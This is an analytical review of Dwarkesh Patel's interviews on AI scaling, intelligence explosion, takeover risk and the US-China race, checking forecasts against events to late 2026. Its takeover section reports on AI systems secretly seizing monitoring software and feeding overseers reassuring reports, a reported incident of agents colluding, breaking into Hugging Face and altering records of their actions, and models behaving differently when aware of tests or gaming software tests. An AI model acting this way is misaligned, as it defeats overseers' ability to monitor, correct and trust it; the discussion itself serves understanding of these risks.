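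Patel doubted that partial automation would help much. He thought a handful of people like Ilya Sutskever made most of the breakthroughs, and that a coding assistant did little for the hardest part of their work. Shulman agreed that some researchers were worth more than ten average ones. But he said AI research also involved a lot of engineering and experiment, and that handing this work to AI would free the best researchers for the rest. He accepted that if such bottlenecks were strong, most of the gains would come only when AI could do the whole job.

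Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how much AI would have to help with AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or training compute. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at around 9%, and said it had been rising. In a note for the AI evaluator METR (2026), two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calculation a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

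### Primate brains and the next ten years

Shulman's model requires AI that is good enough to do research. He thought that scaling would probably produce it, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel had counted the neurons in the brains of many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people have a much longer childhood to learn in. Shulman compared the larger brain to a larger model and the longer childhood to more training.

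Patel asked why other animals had not followed the same path if intelligence was so useful. Shulman said that for most of them the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. An animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a childhood of 30 months, so it would probably die before it could benefit from a long period of learning. Large brains also use energy that could go towards fighting disease or surviving a famine. Language and technology made learning more useful for humans. Predators don't threaten an AI during training, and the developer's costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of training.

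This is good evidence that a larger brain and more learning can account for much of the gap between apes and people. It is weaker evidence about whether language models have the right design to scale in the same way. Shulman thought that animals learned more efficiently than AI models did.

His forecast also depended on how quickly developers were increasing their computing power. The compute used to train AI had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, with nearly half of that growth coming after 2010. He thought developers might cover about half the remaining distance to the compute equivalent of evolution in the next ten years or so. He didn't know where along that distance AGI lay, so he put a large share of his probability on it arriving in that period.

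Shulman thought existing factories could supply enough chips for a $100 billion training run, but that a trillion-dollar run would require new ones. If the scale-up ended without producing AGI, spending could no longer grow much faster than the economy, and progress would slow. This is why his forecast was concentrated in the near term.

### Robots from existing factories

Shulman thought many people could imagine very capable AI running on servers but not how it would affect the physical world. He began with human workers, whom AI could direct through a phone and headset so that people with no experience could do skilled construction or factory work. Until there were enough robots to replace them, people would be more valuable for manual work than for mental work.

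The robot industry was making only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry was making more than 60 million vehicles. Shulman estimated that the mass of those vehicles would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. This is plausible, since 60 million cars weighing 1.5 tonnes each would provide 90 kilograms per robot. He compared converting the car industry to making robots with American industry's switch to military production in the Second World War.

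Shulman then asked how long it would take robots and factories to build an equal number of robots and factories. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. Doubling everything in one year would mean recovering most of that cost in the first year, so he multiplied capital costs by about ten. He expected mass production, better designs and eliminating most wages to cut costs by a similar factor. He therefore estimated that the doubling time would be less than a year at first and later fall to months.

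Both factors of ten are rough guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If costs fell only threefold, the doublings would take much longer. Shulman had evidence that faster growth is physically possible, since some bacteria double in under an hour and some solar-powered ones in a day. But bacteria need the right conditions and don't have to mine metals or build power stations, so they are better evidence of what is physically possible than of how fast industry could grow in its first few years.

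### AI takeover

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023), Shulman argued that control over AI depends mainly on the software that trains, monitors and restricts AI systems. If AI systems secretly took over that software, people could keep receiving reassuring reports after losing control. They might continue to build chips, robots and automated weapons for systems that no longer obeyed them. Using AI to supervise other AI would not help if all the systems aimed to take over. Competition between companies or countries would also make it harder to stop and check.

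Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests communicated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter records of their own actions. The incident showed that AI systems can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend, which supports Shulman's point about relying on AI systems to police each other, but it isn't evidence that the agents wanted power for themselves.

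Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. By takeover he meant the overthrow of the world's governments by force or deception, which excludes a future in which people chose to share society with AI. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he had hoped for another 40 or 50 years to prepare.

These odds are frightening but much better than Yudkowsky's. The two drew different lessons from evolution. Yudkowsky stressed that people use contraception although evolution selected them to reproduce. Shulman pointed out that many people would also refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure, because they care about their children and not just about feeling good. Training by reward can therefore make a system care lastingly about something other than the reward. He thought developers might get AI systems to care about honesty in this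 way, and that a system as trustworthy as a very ethical human would be good enough to help with the next one.

He also expected developers to start with systems too weak to tell reliably when they could get away with something. Developers could create thousands of tempting situations and train against any dishonesty they found. Even if people checked only a thousand samples from billions of AI outputs, training on those samples would change every copy of the next model, whereas catching one criminal in a million would not change the others in this way.

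Shulman told Patel that people could at least judge the results of experiments, even if, as Yudkowsky had argued, they couldn't judge an AI's proposals for alignment. Developers could reward an AI for finding situations that would make a copy of itself lie or sabotage a program, then check whether the copy did so. A conspiracy among AI systems, he said, would have to survive while training pushed its members to expose it. If the first systems turned out to be misaligned, people might still get enough useful work from them to fix the problem before losing control.

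Much of this depends on AI systems being unable to recognise a test. Developers can't take that for granted, because in the later experiments on OpenAI's o3, awareness of being tested reduced the model's misconduct. Shulman proposed looking inside a model for whatever it uses to recognise a test, and making it believe the situation is real. He also worried that there would be little time. Some dangerous motives might appear only when AI was close to human level, and by then, on his figures, software could be doubling every month or two.

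## Whether scaling would continue: the host's essay and the lab researchers, 2023 to 2025

Shulman thought larger training runs would probably produce AI capable of doing research. Six months later, in his essay *Will scaling work?*, Patel presented the arguments for and against through two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, and gave his own view at the end.

### Running out of text

The Skeptic started from an estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 calculations to train, a billion times as many as the largest models of 2023 used. The most efficient way to use extra compute is to increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. On these figures, developers would need 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist, and the Skeptic expected good text to run out in 2024. Closing that gap would take almost 17 doublings of the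 data, of which training on video, or on the same text several times, might provide a few.

That left synthetic data, which models generate themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo had become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, with a clear winner in each game. The Skeptic objects that there is no equally clear way to judge a new line of reasoning, and that searching through possible thoughts would take far more compute than searching through Go moves.

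The Believer answers that a model only has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that attempt, and the success rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety. The developer can then move on to harder problems. The model also doesn't have to judge its own work perfectly, as long as it is better at judging answers than at producing them.

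The Skeptic replies that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody has shown it can add new ones. The essay's argument depends on this point, because Patel thought scaling would fail if synthetic data did not work.

### Whether benchmarks measured anything

The Believer's best evidence was that models had improved predictably over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Developers could also train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before spending 1% of world GDP, whereas Britain had spent 7% of its GDP on railways in 1847.

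The Skeptic doubted that the tests measured intelligence. One question on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, is who was president when Bill Clinton was born. GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the real software problems in SWE-bench, and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Models had been trained on as much text as a person would read in 20,000 years, yet a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother might not be able to name her son.

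The Believer thought that predicting text well required understanding, and said that training on code made models better at reasoning in ordinary language. The claim about code had less support than the essay implies. Patel asked about it in *Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*, his May 2024 interview with John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led its post-training team. Schulman knew of no public experiment that isolated the effect, but added that an experiment on small models might miss it.

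Patel ended with a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right that language models, and anything like them, were a dead end. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the same approach to succeed later, such as in 2045. Patel also assumed that seeing the labs' unpublished results would shorten his timeline, but if he expected that, he should already have shortened it.

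### What researchers were working on in 2024

In March 2024, Sholto Douglas worked on Gemini at Google, and Trenton Bricken studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic. In *How LLMs actually think* (Patel, 2024), Patel asked them why AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had not yet caught on. Douglas blamed a lack of reliability. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish the ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Engineers call each improvement, such as from 99% to 99.9%, another nine of reliability. Progress could look sudden because a small gain per step might turn an agent that nearly always failed into a useful one.

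Patel suggested that models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks, and asked whether this was related to the context window, the amount of text a model can consult at once. Douglas did not think the window had been the limit so far. Gemini's window had just reached a million tokens, enough to hold a large body of code. He thought people underrated this, because a new employee might need months to learn what the model could read immediately. He said that Gemini had learned an obscure language from material in its context window better than a human expert could in a couple of months. Google's technical report put the model only at about the level of a person who had learned from the same material.

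Douglas also described how a lab decides what to try. Researchers have long lists of ideas, so they test each one on small models, then on larger ones, and look for a trend. The trend may not hold, because a change that helps a small model can harm a large one. Working out why an idea failed is often the hardest part. A lab also has to keep doing very large runs, or it may spend months refining methods that stop working at full size.

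Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make Gemini's research about five times as fast. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but Douglas's figures imply about 0.7, so doubling the compute would speed up research by about 62%. Douglas also said that compute and judgement limited his team more than engineering labour did. His account supports the view that a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, though it was one researcher's estimate for one team.

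Schulman expected large gains on long tasks from rewarding models for completing whole projects, since most training data showed them doing one step at a time. Patel asked whether each increase in length, from an hour to a week to a month, would require ten times the compute. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would take more compute, but he thought there might be sudden jumps, because people seem to use much the same mental processes to plan a month ahead as a year ahead, and a model might too.

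He had seen small amounts of training generalize surprisingly widely. Early versions of ChatGPT produced false claims that they could send emails or call a taxi. About 30 examples describing the model's limits were enough to correct this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. Post-training also accounted for most of a 100-point rise in GPT-4's Elo rating, a score based on which of two answers people prefer. A gap of that size means people prefer the newer model's answer about 64% of the time.

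Schulman did not think longer tasks alone would lead to AGI, because models might still lack taste or handle ambiguity badly. But he thought AGI could arrive in two or three years. If it came that early, he wanted the leading companies to agree to limit training and deployment. Patel asked what they would be waiting for during a pause, and Schulman said he didn't have a good answer.

### Chollet's objection and the ARC test

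François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that larger language models would not lead to AGI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *LLMs won't lead to AGI* (2024), he argued that a model memorises a vast number of patterns and small procedures and retrieves whichever fits the question. Memorising more makes the model more skilled at familiar tasks but not more intelligent, he argued, because he took intelligence to be the ability to cope with something new. He attributed some of the models' apparent progress to people patching individual weaknesses by hand, according to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

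Chollet had designed a test of this ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, yellow fills every space that the lines completely enclose. Most people find the puzzles easy, and because each has a different rule, remembering one rule helps little with the next puzzle. On the day of the episode, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize for a solution.

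By the end of 2024 many people thought scaling had stalled. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl noted in an essay that no lab had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4 (discussed on a programmer's blog, Willison 2024). Attention had moved to inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing time for each answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example. In December 2024 its successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with far more computing time. OpenAI had trained it on some of ARC's public puzzles, but Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not.

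Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 uses similar puzzles with more complicated rules, and GPT-5 scored 9.9% on it in August 2025, according to AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, against a human baseline of 100%.

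That changed quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original test, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's best Gemini 4 model both scored above 97% on the games.

Some of the earlier failures came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and nobody designed them for the test.

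So systems built on language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles, which Chollet had doubted. His narrower claim, that a bigger store of patterns would not be enough, has held up better. The models that succeeded had also undergone a lot of reinforcement learning and could reason at length before answering. Skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't always carry over to another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

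### Reinforcement learning in 2025

Douglas had joined Bricken at Anthropic by May 2025, when both returned for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (Patel, 2025). Douglas said the biggest change in the past year was that reinforcement learning on language models had finally worked. It could bring a model to expert level if the training included a clear signal of success, though so far this had been shown mostly in mathematics and competitive programming. Even there the signal was imperfect, because models sometimes found the expected answers to a software test and copied them. He thought AI might do Nobel-winning science before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in science can be checked.

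Patel then raised the Skeptic's old objection, citing a Tsinghua University paper which had found that a model without this training could answer as many questions as one with it, if given enough attempts. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used little compute for reinforcement learning, and that DeepMind's Go programs had learned to beat every human through reinforcement learning alone. Bricken added that real tasks offer so many possible actions that steering a model towards the sensible ones is valuable in itself. The Go programs are good evidence that the method can go beyond what people already know, but they learned in a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

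The labs had barely begun to scale reinforcement learning. Patel recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had put its cost at about $1 million, when the underlying model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas said companies wanted to get the method right before paying for a large run, and that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1.

Douglas thought he had been wrong in 2024 to call reliability the main obstacle for agents. In his view, they could now handle difficult problems with clear limits, but struggled when a task was vague or required changes across many files. Bricken still thought poor reliability explained most of their difficulties.

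They also had new evidence about generalisation. Colleagues at Anthropic had secretly trained a model to misbehave and challenged other teams to find out how, which one team did in 90 minutes. A version of Claude with the same research tools later solved the problem by itself, although nobody had trained it for that job. Douglas took this as a sign that skills were spreading beyond the tasks used in training. However, the work drew heavily on programming and language, where Claude was already strong.

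Douglas expected AI progress in office work to follow progress in coding. He saw no fundamental difference between writing software and using a computer, except that office tasks were harder to set up for automatic grading. He and Bricken argued that even if algorithms stopped improving, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting enough data on each job, because the salaries at stake would easily cover the expense. Patel doubted this and explained why in essays later that year.

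### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Skeptic, 2023: good text runs out | 2024 | Progress continued, increasingly through reinforcement learning |
| Patel, 2023: 70% chance of AGI | 2040 | Open |
| Douglas, 2024: AI can do many of his daily engineering tasks | About 2026 | Correct |
| Schulman, 2024: a model can carry out a whole coding project | 2025–26 | Correct |
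| Schulman, 2024: AI replaces him at work | "Maybe" 2029 | Open |
| Douglas, 2025: agents do a couple of hours of competent coding alone, or nearly a junior engineer's day | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Correct |
| Douglas, 2025: agents book flights and apply three effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | Probably correct |
| Douglas, 2025: agents reliably handle expense receipts and point out what they are unsure of | End of 2026 | Due this month |
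| Douglas, 2025: an AI office worker that can replace a person | Very likely by 2027, almost certain by 2030 | Open |

The coding forecasts were largely accurate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete about half of a set of software tasks that took skilled people nearly five hours. By late 2026, agents often finished work that would take a person a day or more.

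Computer use is harder to judge. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary desktop work that includes image editing, compared with about 72% for people. This suggests that agents could do what Douglas described, but failing one task in four is too often for someone who wants to hand over the job without checking the result.

The lab researchers disagreed with most of their profession. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Events since then have supported the lab researchers' view of the speed of progress, but they don't settle the survey's question, because it is debatable whether reinforcement learning on this scale counts as a current approach.

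### What insiders knew and could say

When Patel wrote his essay, researchers at the big labs were already confident that models could learn from their own attempts. They told him there were many easy things left to try but said they couldn't give details. OpenAI released o1 nine months later. Outsiders had taken the lack of published results to mean the method didn't work, while people at the labs could see early experiments, failed runs and plans for the next model.

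Confidentiality made it hard for listeners to judge such claims, because they heard Douglas's conclusion without the evidence for it. When Patel asked whether training on images made Gemini better at other things, Douglas said that people believed it did, but that he couldn't say much more. In 2025 he also declined to say how labs divided their money between computing and human-designed training tasks.

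Employees also have reasons to be optimistic. They may own shares, they want to recruit, and people who doubt scaling are less likely to join a lab. The Skeptic warned against relying on people with an emotional or financial interest in the outcome. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review of Patel's book, points out that oral historians have traditionally interviewed people outside positions of power, such as steelworkers and miners. Patel also told Douglas and Bricken that his ideas about synthetic data owed a lot to conversations with them, so their agreement with the essay was not independent support for it.

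Inside knowledge was most useful for coding, which the researchers did every day and their employers had made a priority. They were less sure about other work. Patel asked several times whether an AI could do his taxes by May 2026, including going through his email for receipts. Douglas doubted that anyone could trust it to do them well by then. He said success by the end of the year depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train for it, and guessed that one person could solve the problem in a month. Patel had already complained that this wasn't a real prediction. Douglas's answer describes how labs choose what to work on, but it would be hard to prove wrong, because any failure could mean that nobody had tried.

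## Leopold Aschenbrenner and the race with China, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner could speak more freely than researchers still at the big labs, because OpenAI had fired him in April 2024. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays published on 4 June, forecast AGI by 2027 and a struggle between the United States and China to control it. Patel released his four-and-a-half-hour interview with Aschenbrenner the same day. The two were friends, and Patel said Aschenbrenner was probably the most important of the few people who had taught him most about AI.

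### Ten times the power every two years

Aschenbrenner worked out how much electricity, hardware and money it would take for training compute to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year until 2030. He measured future hardware in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Year | Power | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10 megawatts | 25,000 A100s, an older chip | about $500 million |
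| 2024 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 H100s | billions |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million | $1 trillion |

The 100-gigawatt cluster in the last row would use about 876 terawatt-hours if it ran all year, over a fifth of US electricity production. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Patel asked who could build such a cluster. Aschenbrenner said American natural gas could power it if companies dropped their climate commitments, but he accepted that spending would have to speed up.

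The power figures are probably too high for the amount of computing. From 2024 onwards they are based on one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, with no allowance for chips becoming more efficient. If efficiency doubled every two years, the computing he expected in 2030 would need about 12.5 gigawatts.

Aschenbrenner thought revenue would justify the investment. For instance, selling a $100-a-month AI add-on to a third of Microsoft Office's 300 million subscribers would bring in $120 billion a year. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the blogger Zvi agreed that AI would make a lot of money but found this argument unconvincing, because what people will pay for a product often has little to do with how productive it makes them.

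### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner thought that turning a chatbot into a colleague would take both more compute and "unhobbling", the removal of limits that stop a capable model from acting as an agent. Training on human feedback had already removed one such limit. He said it raised raters' preference for a model's answers as much as making the model 100 times larger.

The next limit was thinking time. Aschenbrenner assumed people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could usefully spend on a problem were like three minutes of thought. A few million tokens would be like several months of work, but models got stuck long before that and could not correct their mistakes. Sholto Douglas had expected agents to come from greater reliability at each step. Aschenbrenner thought teaching models to plan, notice errors and try again might be quicker.

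Patel asked why models should learn deliberate thought easily when evolution had taken so long to produce it. Aschenbrenner replied that pre-training had already taught models a great deal about the world, so they might have only a few skills left to learn. He expected learning those skills to take between six months and three years.

He put algorithmic progress at another half an order of magnitude a year. Together with the growth in computing, that multiplies effective compute by 100,000 between 2022 and 2027. He expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. With unhobbling, the result would be an AI that could work like a remote employee by 2027 or 2028. Companies would adopt it quickly because, unlike earlier models, it would not require them to reorganise their work. The 2027 date doesn't quite fit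 his best guess that AGI would need the 10-gigawatt cluster, which his timetable put in 2028, though he said it might come early.

### The forecast in late 2026

Unhobbling was his best technical prediction. Three months after the interview, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so this success is weaker evidence for his method than an outsider's would be. He wrote, however, that his essays drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

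The clusters have roughly kept to schedule. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis by September 2024. In late 2025, Epoch expected several American sites, including ones for Anthropic and OpenAI, to reach about a gigawatt during 2026. But companies also use these sites to serve customers, so a training run may not use the full gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate plan spreads 10 gigawatts over several locations.

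Aschenbrenner expected models to be smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who wrote that AI now outperforms even people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Witt also said Aschenbrenner's essays had correctly predicted that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget.

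The remote employee is closer in software than in other office work, and the forecast has another two years to run.

Aschenbrenner also told Patel that an automated engineer might double the speed of AI research by 2026 or 2027. According to 晓静 (2026), in the Tencent News article *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI assistance alone would then have made improvement about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Aschenbrenner's prediction, although it covers only one company and tasks with clear goals.

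### From superintelligence to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected companies to run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers, who might make ten years of AI progress in one. Superintelligent systems could then work on robotics and weapons, and make a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In the first Gulf War, he said, Western forces were 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and killed about 100 enemy soldiers for each one they lost. A country two years ahead in superintelligence could gain a similar advantage. It might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

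Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by stealing American work, and that the theft would be easy. Stealing a model's weights would give China the finished system. Training methods were worth stealing even earlier, because if algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a three-year lead is equivalent to a cluster about 30 times larger. Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level zero, on a scale where level four meant resisting a state. According to a recent indictment, a Google engineer had taken AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF. Aschenbrenner also thought China could outbuild the United States, because in ten years it had added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid.

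Aschenbrenner was most afraid of a close race. He thought the United States could stop for six months if alignment was going badly and it had a long lead, but would feel unable to stop if its lead was only three months. He therefore wanted companies to protect their secrets and to build their largest clusters in America or allied democracies. If a quarter of the computing power were in Gulf states and their rulers seized it, America would have only three times as much as they did.

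Aschenbrenner thought a company could make itself as secure as a good hedge fund. Keeping out a determined state, he thought, would require isolated computers, thoroughly vetted hardware and staff with security clearances, which only a government could manage. He expected AI companies to end up in a joint project with the government, perhaps like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that backed private firms' COVID vaccines. He presented this mainly as a prediction and said he had "very mixed feelings" about it.

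Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to offer China a deal once they were clearly winning. China would accept limits on its computing power in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence against it. He thought an earlier treaty would be too easy to break. When two countries have 10,000 nuclear warheads each, a few more change little, but if both have none, the first to build one gains an enormous advantage. He argued that a pause just before superintelligence would be like both countries having no warheads, because a country that cheated and got three months ahead might win outright.

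### Patel's objections

Patel asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian government if it meant giving a government control of the most important technology in history. He preferred several companies selling AI widely, so that ordinary businesses would become more capable too. Aschenbrenner replied that only two or three companies could afford the largest clusters, and that one with a six-month lead might be able to overthrow the government. He trusted Congress, the courts and the military's duty to refuse unlawful orders more than he trusted a chief executive. He said these checks had held for over 200 years, and that developers could train AI systems to obey the Constitution.

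Patel found this record less reassuring because American institutions had nearly failed several times and most other countries had done worse. He also thought a government with superintelligence would have less to fear from armed citizens. Nationalisation would be hard to undo, so he wanted to wait for evidence that takeoff would be fast. Aschenbrenner agreed that the government should not take over immediately and expected it to act too late. By then they disagreed mainly about the speed of takeoff. Patel was willing to reconsider if AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year, and said he was "somewhat on the way there".

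Aschenbrenner had much less to say about what would happen afterwards. He expected civilian uses to follow military ones, as Boeing's airliners had followed its bombers. Patel asked why people who owned robot factories and technology decades ahead of everyone else's would trade with the rest of the population. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and that it would be rough.

Patel also asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan, which makes the chips, or bomb the data centre. Aschenbrenner agreed that China would have a strong incentive to strike first, and said that America might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option". His plan is therefore most dangerous while the United States is trying to build its lead. He also said he spoke publicly about the labs' weak security because stealing from them was already so easy. If they had been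 able to resist ordinary spies, he probably would have kept quiet to avoid alerting the Chinese government.

Patel questioned how much secrecy would help. He argued that Chinese researchers would soon think of a simple idea themselves, and that stolen code would be of limited use if success depended on the intuition of a few people. Aschenbrenner gave the example of Enrico Fermi, who kept quiet about measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists chose heavy water instead, and their project fell far behind. Aschenbrenner thought the next advance in reinforcement learning could give America a similar lead.

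In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model and published its training method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so the work may not have been fully independent. But a gap of a few months fits Patel's view better than Aschenbrenner's.

### What Washington took up

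Patel remarked that almost nobody he talked to thought about the geopolitics of AI. That was much less true in Washington. A national commission chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt had urged the government in 2021 to win the AI competition with China, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. As Zvi wrote in response to the interview, both parties already agreed on beating China and applied this to AI without understanding what was at stake. Aschenbrenner added the claim that the prize was superintelligence, only a few years away, and the idea of a government project to build it.

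The essays were widely read. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised them in ten points within three weeks, and Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media that September. Any effect in Washington is much harder to trace to the interview, because Aschenbrenner made the same case there and in the essays on the same day.

The interview publicised Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. He told Patel that the company's stated reason was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers. He said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending its board a memo about poor security, and had told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

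In October 2024, President Biden ordered agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. The order resembles Aschenbrenner's advice, but Biden had commissioned the policy a year earlier, before the essays appeared.

On 19 November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. The timing and the Manhattan Project comparison suggest his influence but do not prove it. The commission had been writing about the threat from China for more than 20 years, and people had compared AI to the atomic bomb long before 2024.

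The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not Aschenbrenner's plan. In May 2025 it backed a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the sort of deal he had warned against. Its AI Action Plan that July, subtitled "Winning the Race", relied on private companies and lighter regulation. In November it compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim was to use AI in scientific research, not to build superintelligence in secret. The race also became central to the AI 2027 scenario, but by 2026 others were calling for a treaty or a pause.

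### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence determines national power, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the United States gets it. A rushed project is more likely to lose control of its AI, and if it succeeds, the people in charge of it may escape democratic control. Aschenbrenner accepted most of these dangers but argued that China would race anyway, so stopping would only give it the lead.

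That answer depends on whether each country could check that the other had stopped. Patel pointed out that satellites can see data centres and that their power use is hard to hide. Aschenbrenner worried that a country could break an agreement too quickly for anyone to respond. This is a serious problem if better software alone can produce superintelligence on existing chips. If progress also requires new factories and power stations, inspectors have much more time, and the case for a treaty is stronger than he allowed.

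Schmidt, whose commission had promoted competition with China, later opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argued that China would respond to one with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. It proposed that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had expected the same attacks but concluded that America should get further ahead. Deterrence works only if a rival notices the attempt in time, and an intelligence explosion in software might look like ordinary research until it was well under way.

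Zvi thought that if cooperation failed, it would more likely be because America refused than because China did. He saw little evidence about which country would be more reckless. He added that as long as China can steal the weights, faster American software research doesn't help, because China can steal the better models it produces.

His most important objection was that Aschenbrenner was far too optimistic about alignment. Winning the race helps only if the winner can control the system it builds. Aschenbrenner wanted to use America's lead to make AI safe, but a government that believes it is fighting for survival might use that lead to develop weapons instead.

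### The fund

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was starting an investment firm to bet on AGI. His first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. When Patel asked how he would avoid the mistake of investors who were right about the internet but wrong about the timing, he replied, "Not blowing up is task number one and two." He wanted the firm to give him influence as well as profits, since most people who understood AI worked at labs and could not speak openly.

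By July 2026 the fund, also called Situational Awareness, held $45 billion. It had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, and when chip stocks fell, its lenders demanded more collateral. Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that the fund sold its leveraged shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, which left it with around $10 billion.

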